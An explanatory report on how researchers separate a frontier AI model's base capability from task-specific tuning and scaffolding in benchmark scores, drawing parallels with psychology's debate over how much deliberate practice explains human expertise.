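# Separating base capability from task-specific tuning in evaluations of frontier AI models

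## What does it mean to separate a model's base capability from its tuning?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developers train it in several rounds, and most of what outsiders know about its abilities comes from test scores, such as the percentage of programming tasks it completes correctly. Each score depends on what the model learned in its long first round of training on general text, what later training added for tasks like those in the test, and the help it gets from the software around it. Base capability is what a model can do, or can be made to do with modest further work, because of that first round. Task-specific tuning is training aimed at one kind of task, at any stage. Separating the two means finding out how much each contributes to a score or to a difference between two scores.

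The distinction matters for safety because developers and regulators base safeguards on measured levels of dangerous ability. If a model scores low only because it has had too little tuning, someone with a copy of it and a modest budget may be able to raise the score. Tuning for one test can also produce a high score that overstates what the model can do elsewhere.

### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts.

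In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) expresses this as maximising the sum of log P(x_t | x_<t) over all positions t, where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is everything before it. To predict scientific papers and computer programs well, a model has to learn a good deal about science and programming. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but may not follow instructions or hold a conversation.

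In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. The training objective is almost the same as in pretraining, but the sum runs only over the answer's tokens, given the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt (for example, by running a program's tests), and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers don't need to write example answers, but they do need a way to tell success from failure.

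The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents these stages for a family of six open models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, or weights. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. This stage used most of the computing power. Later the team made five copies of the model and trained each by reinforcement learning in a different domain, such as search or scientific reasoning. They merged the copies' weights into one model, tested it, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations that targeted the gaps found in testing. The reinforcement learning and the final fine-tuning together took 13.3 days.

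In practice, the line between base and tuning has blurred, chiefly because of a stage called mid-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's version, which trains the model on up to 500 billion more tokens. Most of these come from whole code repositories and records of how programmers changed them, and about a tenth come from recordings of AI agents at work. Like pretraining, this is large-scale training on natural data, but it also prepares the model for a particular kind of task. It seems to matter a good deal for later training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which Llama models, which usually respond poorly to reinforcement learning, did about as well as stronger Qwen models after the Llama models had mid-training on structured reasoning.

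Strictly defined, a base model has had only pretraining, and post-training is everything after that, including mid-training (many developers use "post-training" for the last stages only). But pretraining can itself include tuning, so even a strictly defined base model may already have been trained on the kinds of tasks used to test it. For example, the pretraining data that the K2 Team released include 159 gigabytes of instruction-following examples in the style of fine-tuning data, out of 21.6 terabytes in all.

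### Prompts, scaffolds and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls one attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. The same model can pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next, so testers usually run several trials and average the results. They also choose the prompt (the text that sets out the task), and a better prompt can raise a score without changing the model's weights.

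On its own, a model only produces text. To repair a program, it needs other software to show it the files, run the commands it writes, return the results, decide what to keep when the record grows too long, and end the attempt. This software is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness. Anthropic notes that evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

Small choices in a scaffold can have a large effect on a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its official scaffold used to discard a model's private reasoning after every move and drop the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran its model GPT-5.6 Sol with the reasoning kept and the older material summarised, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights (*How enabling two settings tripled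 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

Training can also fit a model to a scaffold, which makes the parts of a score hard to separate. The K2 Team tested their largest model at successive stages of training on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The scaffold, Terminus-2, requires every reply to be in a set format and rejects any it cannot read. After mid-training, the model passed 37.8% of trials. Reinforcement learning raised this to 46.1% without using any tasks related to the benchmark, so the 8.3-point gain is transfer from other tasks. The final fine-tuning, whose data included recordings of agents working in Terminus-2, raised the pass rate to 70.2%. Over that last step, rejected replies fell from 3.26 per trial to 0.11. The model also began to wait when the terminal stalled, as the agents in the recordings did, instead of sending repeated interrupt commands.

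The fine-tuning data covered much besides the scaffold, so it would be wrong to attribute all 24.1 points of the last step to familiarity with the scaffold. This kind of record shows when a score rose but doesn't establish why. It also leaves open what counts as being able to do a task. If a model can work out the right command but sends it in a format the scaffold rejects, whether it "can do" the task depends on what the tester wanted to know.

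### Three targets of measurement

Teachers face this difficulty when two students both score 70 on an exam, but one spent three weeks on past papers and the other did not prepare. The marks correctly record what each student could do on the day, but they are a poor guide to who would do better on a different paper or after a term of proper teaching. Most people would bet on the student who did not cram, but they could be wrong, because the crammer might have scored 70 without cramming. To find out, the teacher would have to give both students the same preparation or set a paper that neither had prepared for.

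A test score can measure at least three things. The first is the model as released, which testers measure by direct evaluation, running it with no extra training and under the same conditions as the models it is compared with. The second is the model's potential, the performance it reaches after a stated amount of preparation. Under direct evaluation, an inferior model may score higher only because it was better prepared, so *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compares potential by giving every model the same task training before the test. The third is the complete model–scaffold system, which is what a customer uses.

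An invented pair of models, Alder and Birch, shows how the ranking can turn over. Both take a benchmark of 100 programming tasks.

| What the testers measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| As released, both in the same plain scaffold | 62 | 54 |
| After the same extra task training, same plain scaffold | 66 | 74 |
| As released, each in its own maker's scaffold | 81 | 70 |

Alder's maker had already trained it on thousands of similar tasks, so further training on them adds only 4 points. Birch had been trained on almost none and gains 20. Alder again scores higher as a complete system, because its maker built a good scaffold and trained Alder to work in it. All of these results are sound. A company that wants a coding assistant to use now should choose Alder, while one that plans to train a model on its own code should start from Birch.

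The result in the middle row depends on how much training the testers chose to give. With a tenth as much, Birch might still be behind, and with ten times as much, Alder might catch up. Equal extra training also doesn't remove Alder's earlier practice. It reduces the advantage from that practice only to the extent that practice has diminishing returns.

Evaluators often publish scores without stating what they are meant to measure. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, now publishes two results under separate labels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard scaffold is used to compare models through the same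 minimal interface, while the "provider adapter" is used to test how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter. Neither score isolates the effect of pretraining, since both come from the model as OpenAI released it.

### Correlation, variance share and interaction

Attempts to divide a score between its causes, in people or in machines, rest on a few statistical ideas. Correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Take five invented models, each with a score for its base model and a score on some benchmark after tuning:

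| Model | Base score | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 60 |
| D | 40 | 50 |
| E | 50 | 70 |

The averages are 30 and 50. Multiplying each model's distances from the two averages and adding up the products gives 200 + 200 + 0 + 0 + 400 = 800. The squared distances add up to 1,000 for the base scores and 1,000 for the benchmark scores. The correlation, r, is the sum of products divided by the square root of the product of those two totals, which is 800/1,000, or 0.8.

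Squaring the correlation gives the variance share, the fraction of the differences in one quantity that goes with the other. Here it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the best straight-line prediction of the benchmark scores from the base scores accounts for 640 of the 1,000 units of squared spread and misses the other 360. Squaring makes modest correlations look small, since 0.5 becomes 25% and 0.3 becomes 9%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) also uses a squared correlation, defining the reliability of a ranking as the one between the scores testers observe and the scores they would get by averaging over all the conditions they care about.

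A variance share describes differences between the models in a group, not the makeup of any one model's score. A pretraining share of 64% does not mean that 64% of model E's score of 70 came from pretraining. If all five developers had used the same tuning, tuning's share of the variance would be zero, even if none of the models could have answered a single question without it. Shares are also hard to assign when causes are correlated. A developer that spends more on pretraining probably spends more on tuning too, so part of the spread in scores can't be clearly attributed to either one.

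Experiments that vary one thing at a time do better, and their results can be described as main effects and interactions. Suppose a small base model scores 20 before tuning and 30 after it, and a large one scores 40 before and 50 after. Tuning adds 10 points to each model, so its average effect, called its main effect, is 10. The main effect of size is 20. Now suppose that tuning takes the small model only from 20 to 25 but the large one from 40 to 65. The main effect of tuning is now 15, the average of 5 and 25, which is not the gain for either model. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of tuning depends on the size of the model.

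When size and tuning interact, the share of a gain credited to tuning depends on which change we count first. The small untuned model scores 20 and the large tuned one scores 65, a rise of 45 points. If we enlarge the model first, size accounts for 20 of those points and tuning for 25. If we tune first, tuning accounts for 5 and size for 40. Both splits add up to 45, so there is no single answer to how much of the rise tuning caused.

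Real training runs show the pattern, if less neatly. Singhal and colleagues gave a model 100 billion tokens of mid-training and compared it with the same model without mid-training, after giving both the same fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where agents repair real software in several programming languages, mid-training raised the score by 8.2 points after a short fine-tuning run and by 3.7 points after one three times as long. On the related SWE-bench Verified, the gain instead grew from 0.8 points to 3.8 with the longer run. Some of that is probably noise, but quoting one number as the effect of mid-training would be rash.

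The same distinction determines whether changing the scaffold changes a ranking. A scaffold that adds 10 points to every model has a main effect and leaves the order unchanged, as Hardy and colleagues point out. A scaffold that suits some models better than others can change the order. How well the scaffold suits each model is part of what someone choosing a product wants to measure, but it is a source of error when ranking the models themselves.

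ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra appear to show an extreme interaction between reasoning effort and scaffold. In the standard scaffold, the model scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort and 35.2% with reasoning off, a gap of 27.5 points. With the provider adapter, the scores were 98.6% and 96.7%, a gap of 1.9 points. A score of 96.7% can rise by at most 3.3 points, so the small second gap is weak evidence that reasoning effort hardly matters once the scaffold is good. If the scores are treated as success rates, which is only roughly right because ARC-AGI-3 also rewards using few moves, full effort multiplies the odds of success by about 3.1 in the standard scaffold and about 2.4 with the adapter, and most of the interaction disappears. Hardy and colleagues fit their models on a log-odds scale for this sort of reason, since plain percentages are misleading near the floor and ceiling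 of a test.

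## How much of human expertise does practice explain?

Psychologists have tried for more than thirty years to measure how much practice contributes to skilled performance. They have mostly estimated the share of variance in performance that practice explains, and their estimates range from 12% to 61%. The highest estimate is based on a subset of the studies used for the lowest. Most of the gap comes from decisions about what to count as practice and how much error to allow for in the data. Anyone who divides AI models' scores between pretraining and tuning has to make similar decisions.

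The modern debate began with Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*. They argued that differences in the level people finally reach "can largely be accounted for" by how much they have practised, with only a small role for innate ability. This position is now called the deliberate-practice view. By deliberate practice they meant effortful work on specific weaknesses, with feedback, as distinct from playing for fun or performing for pay. For example, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour baseball game, but can face several hundred, chosen to expose a weakness, in three hours with a dedicated pitcher.

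### The violinist study and its replication

Ericsson and his colleagues tested the idea at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors there named students with the potential to become international soloists, and ten of those students formed the "best" group. The researchers added ten "good" violinists from the same department and ten from the music-education department, which had lower admission standards. They matched the groups for age and sex. Each student then estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin.

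By age 18 the best group had practiced an average of 7,410 hours, the good group 5,301 and the future music teachers 3,420. Ten middle-aged members of two leading Berlin orchestras reported 7,336 hours by the same age, almost the same as the best students. The students' estimates of their current weekly practice correlated 0.74 with diaries they kept for a week, and were 5.2 hours too high on average. The groups did not differ in how far they overestimated.

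The design could not show that practice caused the differences, because students who found the violin easy may have chosen to practise more. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed their studies to test this possibility. The interviews could also have biased the practice estimates towards the expected result. The interviewers told students the purpose of the study, and *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) found no sign that the Berlin interviewers were unaware of each student's group.

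Macnamara and Maitra therefore repeated the study in Cleveland with 39 violinists, 13 in each group. Their interviewers did not know which group each student was in, and the students did not know the study's purpose or that there were groups.

| Average hours of practice alone by age 18 | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
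| Least accomplished group | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland the good violinists had practised more than the best ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups had practised far more than the least accomplished students. Practice accounted for 26% of the variance in skill, compared with the 48% that Macnamara and Maitra give for the original study. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the 48% comes from merging the two better Berlin groups and comparing them with the music teachers. The test statistics in the 1993 article imply about 38% for a comparison of all three groups, so the real drop was probably smaller.

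The two top groups in Cleveland may also have been close in skill. The best violinists had successfully entered an average of 13.3 competitions and the good ones 8.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Berlin, the averages were 2.9 and 0.6. If the Cleveland groups barely differed in skill, there was little difference for practice to explain. The replication undermines the claim that hours of practice separate the best violinists from the good ones, but it supports the weaker claim that practice separates both groups from less accomplished players.

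### What 88 studies show together

Chance can strongly affect results from samples of only 30 or 39 students. In *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) conducted a meta-analysis, combining the results of all the usable studies they could find. They screened 9,331 records and kept 88 studies with 11,135 participants, which supplied 157 correlations between accumulated practice and performance. They included only studies that cited Ericsson's work, measured skill, and measured the amount of some activity that the reviewers could interpret as deliberate practice. Only 10 of the correlations were negative. The average correlation was 0.35, which means that practice explained 12% of the variance in performance.

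Many later papers give 14% for the same meta-analysis because Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald corrected it in a 2018 *Corrigendum*. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald's later review, *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020), gives the revised average correlation as 0.38. The shares for individual fields changed by a percentage point or two.

| Field | Correlations pooled in 2014 | Variance share, 2014 | Variance share, corrected |
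|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 157 | 12% | 14% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of fields. Half of the participants were in education studies, mostly university students whose "performance" was a course grade or a grade average. With fewer students and more chess players, the same method would have given a higher average. The figure for professions comes from only 321 people, including programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers, and is too uncertain to support any conclusion about work in general.

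Practice explained more where the task was predictable. In the 2014 figures, its share was 24% for activities like running, 12% for activities like fencing and 4% for activities like handling an emergency in an aircraft. The share also depended on how researchers measured practice. It was 20% in studies that interviewed people about their past, 12% in those that used questionnaires and only 5% in those that had people log their practice as it happened. Macnamara and colleagues presume that logs are more accurate than memory, and they suggest that better measurement might shrink the effect further. They may be right, but nobody has logged an expert's practice from childhood to mastery, and a low correlation over a shorter period may mean only that one term's practice predicts little of the skill built up over many years.

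### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that most of the 88 studies had not measured deliberate practice. They say the original definition requires a qualified teacher who assesses the individual student, sets a goal the student can picture, and prescribes an activity that gives immediate feedback and allows repeated attempts. They use "purposeful practice" for goal-directed work without such a teacher and "naive practice" for simply doing the activity, such as playing matches with friends.

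Ericsson and Harwell re-examined the 157 correlations in the meta-analysis and kept only those that met three conditions. The study had to measure reproducibly superior performance in a recognised field, the practice had to aim at that same performance, and people had to have practised alone or under individual supervision. These conditions removed nearly all the research on education, including a study of nursing students that counted hours in lectures and seminars as practice. They also removed coaches' ratings of their own players, team training, and sight-reading tests given to musicians who were training to perform memorised pieces. Ericsson and Harwell also dropped three correlations that came from data already counted elsewhere in the meta-analysis.

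Some of their objections are hard to dispute. For example, one study of athletes recorded many activities separately. International-level athletes reported eight times as much individual coaching as state-level athletes, while state-level athletes spent nearly twice as long watching their sport on television. Macnamara and her co-authors combined the differences across all the activities, which hid the contrast in coaching.

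Fourteen correlations met the stricter rules. They averaged 0.54, which means practice explained 29% of the variance. That is about double the 14% from the full set, but much of the rise comes from leaving out classrooms and workplaces. All but one of the fourteen concern games, music or sports, where the broad definition already gave 20% to 24%. Under the stricter rules, the share barely changed for games (24% to 25%), but rose from 20% to 34% for sports and from 23% to 50% for music, though the music figure rests on only three correlations. Ericsson and Harwell also set their rules after every study's results were public, which makes it easier to favour a conclusion unintentionally.

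The critics' main complaint is that the definition of deliberate practice keeps changing. The 1993 article describes it as activities a teacher designs, but the same page also has a looser description, activities "specially designed to improve the current level of performance". Hambrick and colleagues found later papers in which Ericsson allowed "the performers themselves" to design the practice. They also report that in a 2014 commentary Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including his own research on darts, Scrabble and spelling contests, which he had earlier cited as evidence for deliberate practice. Five years later, he and Harwell classed eight correlations as deliberate practice, seven of them from studies he had rejected in 2014. He had previously required a teacher to supervise most of the practice, but now some individual sessions with a teacher were enough.

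If teacher-guided practice is the most effective kind, hours of it should predict skill better than hours of practice in general. Ericsson and Harwell found average correlations of 0.56 for practice with a teacher's guidance and 0.51 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the Cleveland study, teacher-designed practice accounted for 23% of the variance and all practice alone for 26%. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* defends a strict definition of deliberate practice because its most important feature is that it fits the individual. A teacher's involvement may be a poor measure of that fit. Naive practice, which means merely taking part in the activity, does seem to matter less. In eight studies that recorded both kinds, it correlated 0.39 with performance, compared with 0.51 for purposeful or deliberate practice, though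 Ericsson and Harwell could not formally test that difference.

### Correcting for measurement error

Ericsson and Harwell's highest figure, 61%, comes from adjusting their 29% for measurement error. People misremember how much they practised, and a golfer's score varies from round to round. Random errors like these make two quantities look less closely related than they are. A measure's reliability is the fraction of the spread in its scores that reflects real differences between people, so a reliability of 0.8 means that a fifth of the spread is noise.

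A correlation compares how much two quantities vary together with how much each varies on its own. Random error widens the spread of each quantity but, on average, adds nothing to the way they vary together, so the correlation falls. The standard correction reverses this:

r_true = r_observed / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose practice and performance correlate at 0.5 and both measures have a reliability of 0.8. To correct for measurement error, we divide 0.5 by the square root of 0.8 × 0.8, which gives a correlation of 0.625. Squaring the correlations shows that practice explains 25% of the variance in performance before the correction and 39% after it. The corrected figure is a share of the reliable variance, which is the variance in performance that remains after removing the noise.

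Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance, which raises their correlation from 0.54 to 0.78. Applying the same formula to both sets of studies separates the effect of the definition from the effect of the assumed error:

| Data | Uncorrected | Both reliabilities 0.8 | Practice 0.6, performance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 88 studies (r = 0.38) | 14% | 23% | 30% |
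| Ericsson and Harwell's 14 correlations (r = 0.54) | 29% | 46% | 61% |

The stricter selection of studies roughly doubles the share that practice explains, and the correction with the lower reliability doubles it again. Measured in doublings, about half of the gap between 14% and 61% therefore depends on what counts as deliberate practice.

Neither side can say for certain which reliability is right. Ericsson and Harwell point out that even estimates of current practice correlate only 0.60 to 0.75 with diaries, and they expect memories from 15 or 20 years ago to be worse. Hambrick and his co-authors reply that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of such estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. Those figures come from asking people the same question twice, and someone who misremembers the same way both times gives a consistent but wrong answer. The reliability of performance also varies, from 0.93 within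 a season for cross-country skiers to 0.36 for triathletes, so using 0.8 for every field is a rough guess.

The formula also assumes that the errors are random. Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues (2014), in *Facing facts about deliberate practice*, note that people may estimate their past practice from their current skill. Such errors would raise the observed correlation, and the correction would then inflate it further. Hambrick and colleagues also object that anyone disappointed by a correlation can blame the measurements, which makes the theory impossible to refute. There is some limit to the correction, however, because no correlation can exceed 1, and reliabilities of 0.5 for both measures would raise Ericsson and Harwell's 0.54 to 1.08. On this evidence, a corrected share anywhere from about 30% to 60% seems defensible for games, music and sports.

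Even the lower end of that range would make practice a strong predictor. Platz and colleagues analyzed 13 music studies and found a corrected correlation of 0.61 between practice and musical skill, or about 37% of the variance. Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues calculate that this leaves room for two more predictors, unrelated to practice or each other, with correlations of 0.56 each. Practice could therefore be the best single predictor of musical skill while explaining well under half of the variance.

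### The chess masters' hours

People can need very different amounts of practice to reach the same standard. In a study published in 2007, Gobet and Campitelli questioned 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires. Practice correlated 0.42 with chess rating, which means it explained about 18% of the variance in ratings. According to Hambrick and colleagues, the players who became masters had needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of study and group practice, almost an eightfold range.

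That spread counts against the "10,000-hour rule", which the journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularised in *Outliers*, based on the violinist study. Some players became masters in a third of that time, and others needed more than 20,000 hours. Ericsson and Harwell reject the rule too, and Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes around 25,000 hours.

Talent is not the only possible explanation for the quick players. They may have studied better material or started younger, since Gobet and Campitelli found that players who started earlier tended to have higher ratings, even among those with equal practice. Ericsson and Harwell, who cite a range of 1,612 to 14,196 hours for solitary study in the same research, suspect that some of the slower players had spent years on mostly social play. Each end of the range is also one person's recollection. And the range covers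 only players who became masters, so we can't tell from it how many others studied for 20,000 hours without becoming masters.

### What both sides now accept

Both sides agree that people acquire expertise gradually and only through training, and that training can produce enormous gains. Their standard example is a college student who could at first repeat back about 7 random digits, which is typical, and could repeat back 79 after more than 200 hours of practice.

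Those points concern change within one person, whereas a share of variance describes only differences within a group, whether of people or AI models. Practice could explain none of the variation in skill even among piano pupils with very different hours of practice, if the quick learners stopped once they played well and the slow ones continued until they caught up. Hambrick and his co-authors also distinguish the two questions, and they describe practice as important both statistically and in everyday terms.

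Both sides also treat total hours as a crude measure. Ericsson and Harwell write that even error-free records of practice and performance would not correlate perfectly, because one hour of practice can be worth much more than another. Harwell and Southwick, who defend Ericsson's approach, reject the idea that his claims require practice to explain most of the variance. Their position is hard to reconcile with the 1993 statement that practice "largely" accounts for individual differences, but it brings the two sides closer. The critics agreed with Ericsson in *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016) that research following people over time would deepen the understanding of expertise.

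They still disagree about what explains the rest. Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues suggest starting age, working memory and genes, while Ericsson and Harwell argue that, apart from height and body size, genes have so far explained remarkably little. Researchers cannot settle this from the size of the unexplained share, because it also includes differences in teaching, quality of practice and luck. They have tried to separate these from ability with twin and longitudinal studies.

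## How have researchers told ability from practice in people?

Counting hours of practice cannot show whether practice makes people good at something or whether people who are good at it practise more. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing identical twins, following the same people for years and giving everyone the same training. They have also studied experts directly, but a sample of only successful people can make a helpful trait look useless or even harmful.

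### Identical twins who practised different amounts

Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes and usually grow up in the same home. If one has practised the piano for 3,000 hours and the other for 500, neither their genes nor their parents can easily explain a difference in their musical ability. So if practice builds musical ability, the twin who practised more should usually have more of it. Researchers call this comparison the co-twin method.

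*Practice Does Not Make Perfect* (Mosing, Madison and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,500 Swedish twins, who reported their past music practice and took listening tests of rhythm, melody and pitch. Across the whole sample, people who had practised more scored somewhat better, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.36. Within identical pairs, the twin who had practised more did no better than the other.

Practice itself was 40% to 70% heritable, which means that genetic differences between people accounted for that fraction of the variance in their practice. The simplest way to estimate heritability is to compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half as much of the genetic variation:

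heritability ≈ 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

Suppose that hours of practice correlate 0.60 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability estimate of 50%. This method assumes that fraternal twins grow up in surroundings as similar as those of identical twins, which is debatable. Still, if heritability is anywhere near this level, hours of practice partly reflect inherited traits. Someone with an inherited taste for music, or the stamina to keep at it, will practice more, so traits like these may explain some of the variance attributed to practice in meta-analyses.

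The usual objection to the twin study is that participants didn't have to play anything. In the pitch test, for example, they heard two tones and said whether the second was higher or lower, which is not what a violinist spends years practising. Mosing, Hambrick and Ullén (2019), in *Predicting Musical Aptitude and Achievement*, used data from the same survey and found that practice correlated 0.30 with the listening tests (9% of the variance) but 0.61 with musical achievement (37%). They measured achievement on a seven-step scale, from no involvement in music to a professional career with national or international recognition. This scale is also flawed, because people who perform in public have to practise for their performances. Part of the higher correlation may therefore reflect how active people are in music rather than how well they play.

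Errors in remembered practice hours also distort a twin comparison more than an ordinary one. Subtracting one twin's hours from the other's removes much of the real variation, because twins are alike, but none of the random error. If reports of practice have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate 0.6 between identical twins, the reliability of the difference is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.5. Half of the variation in the reported differences between twins is then noise, and with a reliability of 0.7 it would be three quarters. That much noise would shrink the measured effect of practice to a half or a quarter of its real size, so a strong effect should still have been visible in a large sample. The twin study is therefore good evidence that practice does little to improve the ability to hear fine differences in sound, but it is much weaker evidence about learning to play.

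### Following chess players for two decades

A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, so researchers can record practice as it happens and see what follows. Chess suits this design because federations record every rated game. A player's Elo rating rises with each win and falls with each loss, by an amount that depends on the opponent's strength.

Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, tracked 90 Austrian chess players and found that intelligence and practice interact rather than simply adding up. With the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and held off decline better in old age. If that is right, no single figure can express how much practice contributes to chess skill.

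In *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (2022), the statistician Bruno Wiesend disputes the analysis. He reports that the model accounted for 10.7% of the variation in ratings before the researchers added interactions and 47.0% afterwards. Those interactions involved age as well as practice and numerical intelligence, so the improvement can't be attributed to intelligence and practice alone. Wiesend also points out that the ratings cover 1994 to 2016, but the players took the intelligence tests only once, in 2003 or 2004. The researchers measured practice by the number of tournament games played in a year, which leaves out study at home. The players had also volunteered after seeing announcements that offered them information about their intelligence and personality, which may have attracted an unusual mix of people.

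Wiesend's most serious criticism is that the model treated every rating as an independent observation, although each player supplied about 20. The study had test scores for only 90 players, so it had far fewer separate pieces of evidence about intelligence than it had ratings. To show the effect, Wiesend fitted the same kind of model to 90 German players. At first, playing 60 games a year instead of 20 seemed to raise ratings significantly. Once the model allowed each player an individual curve, extra games made a moderate difference in youth and none in adulthood. Wiesend concludes that stronger players enter more tournaments because they enjoy what they are good at.

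That reanalysis weakens the 2019 result but doesn't overturn it. The German records contain no intelligence scores, so Wiesend could not test the interaction itself. Fitting a separate curve to each player can also hide real benefits of practice. If someone plays 60 games every year and improves because of it, that improvement becomes part of the player's own curve, and only the effect of unusually busy or quiet years remains. The journal declined to publish Wiesend's critique and left the article unchanged.

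Evidence from music is mixed. In the Swedish survey, Mosing, Hambrick and Ullén also found that practice went with larger differences in achievement among people with higher intelligence scores. But Swaminathan and Schellenberg, whom they cite, found a link between musical training and musical competence only among people with low intelligence scores. Mosing, Hambrick and Ullén had expected lessons to make practice more effective, as Ericsson's theory implies, but each hour of practice went with a smaller difference in achievement among people who had taken more lessons. Perhaps lessons and solitary practice partly replace each other.

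### Giving everyone the same training

Both of these designs rely on practice that people chose for themselves. An experimenter can avoid that problem by teaching everyone, in the same way, a skill that hardly anyone has and then measuring how well each person performs. The psychologist Ackerman has demanded a similar test of the deliberate-practice view. *Beyond Born versus Made* (Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues, 2016) reports that Ackerman sees no reason to believe that just anyone can become an expert until Ericsson produces expertise in a randomly selected group.

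The psychologists Reinhold Kliegl and Paul Baltes had used a version of this design in the 1980s, which they called "testing the limits". Kliegl, Smith and Baltes (1989) taught young adults (aged 19 to 29) and older adults (aged 65 to 83) to memorise lists of words with the method of loci. The learner first memorises a fixed series of landmarks, then links each word on the list to the next landmark with a vivid mental image. To recall the list in order, the learner mentally revisits the landmarks. The researchers wanted to know whether this training would narrow or widen the gap between the groups. If older people had done worse only because they were out of practice or used poor strategies, equal training should have narrowed the gap.

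After training, both the young and the older adults recalled several times as many words in the right order as before, but the gap between the groups widened until their scores barely overlapped. Baltes and Kliegl (1992) extended the training to 38 sessions, and even then none of the older adults scored above the young adults' average. Giving both groups the same training revealed a difference in the capacity to learn that their scores before training had partly hidden.

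Whether a gap has widened can depend on whether researchers measure it as a difference or a ratio. Suppose one group improves from 6 words to 30 and another from 4 to 20. The gap grows from 2 words to 10, but the first group recalls 1.5 times as many words as the second both before and after. The loss of overlap between the groups is more convincing, because it depends only on how people rank and would look the same on any scale that keeps them in order. After the training, hardly any older people could outperform some of the young ones, although more could before.

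Ericsson also insisted on distinguishing present performance ("what is") from performance after training ("what could be"), in an abstract reproduced in Progress Focused's *Anders Ericsson responds to criticisms* (2013). Testing the limits measures performance after training directly, but only for the training that the experimenters provide. A few dozen sessions on one memory technique are very different from ten years of violin lessons. A course that relies on quick mental imagery may also suit young people better than old ones, so a different course might have left a smaller gap between them. And the studies compared age groups, so they don't show how far training would separate people of the same age.

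### Why intelligence stops predicting skill among the best

For most skills that take years to learn, researchers can't assign people to training, so they study people who have already become good. They have often found little or no link between intelligence and skill in such groups. In *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, Kell and Wai (2019) discuss a common explanation called range restriction, in which experts are too similar to each other for a link to show. Height matters a great deal in basketball, for example, but it will predict very little about how well players perform in a team where everyone is between 200 and 205 centimetres tall.

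In *Does chess need intelligence?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2006) tested 57 children from school chess clubs in Oxfordshire. The children took four parts of a standard intelligence test, solved chess problems, and kept diaries of their chess practice for about half a year. Scores on the chess problems correlated 0.55 with IQ and 0.90 with practice. Age and gender explained 43% of the variance in those scores. Adding IQ raised this to 57%, and then adding practice raised it to 86%. The researchers entered IQ before practice because intelligence may lead children to practise more, while practising chess is unlikely to raise intelligence. Entering practice first would have given IQ a smaller share, since brighter children also practised more.

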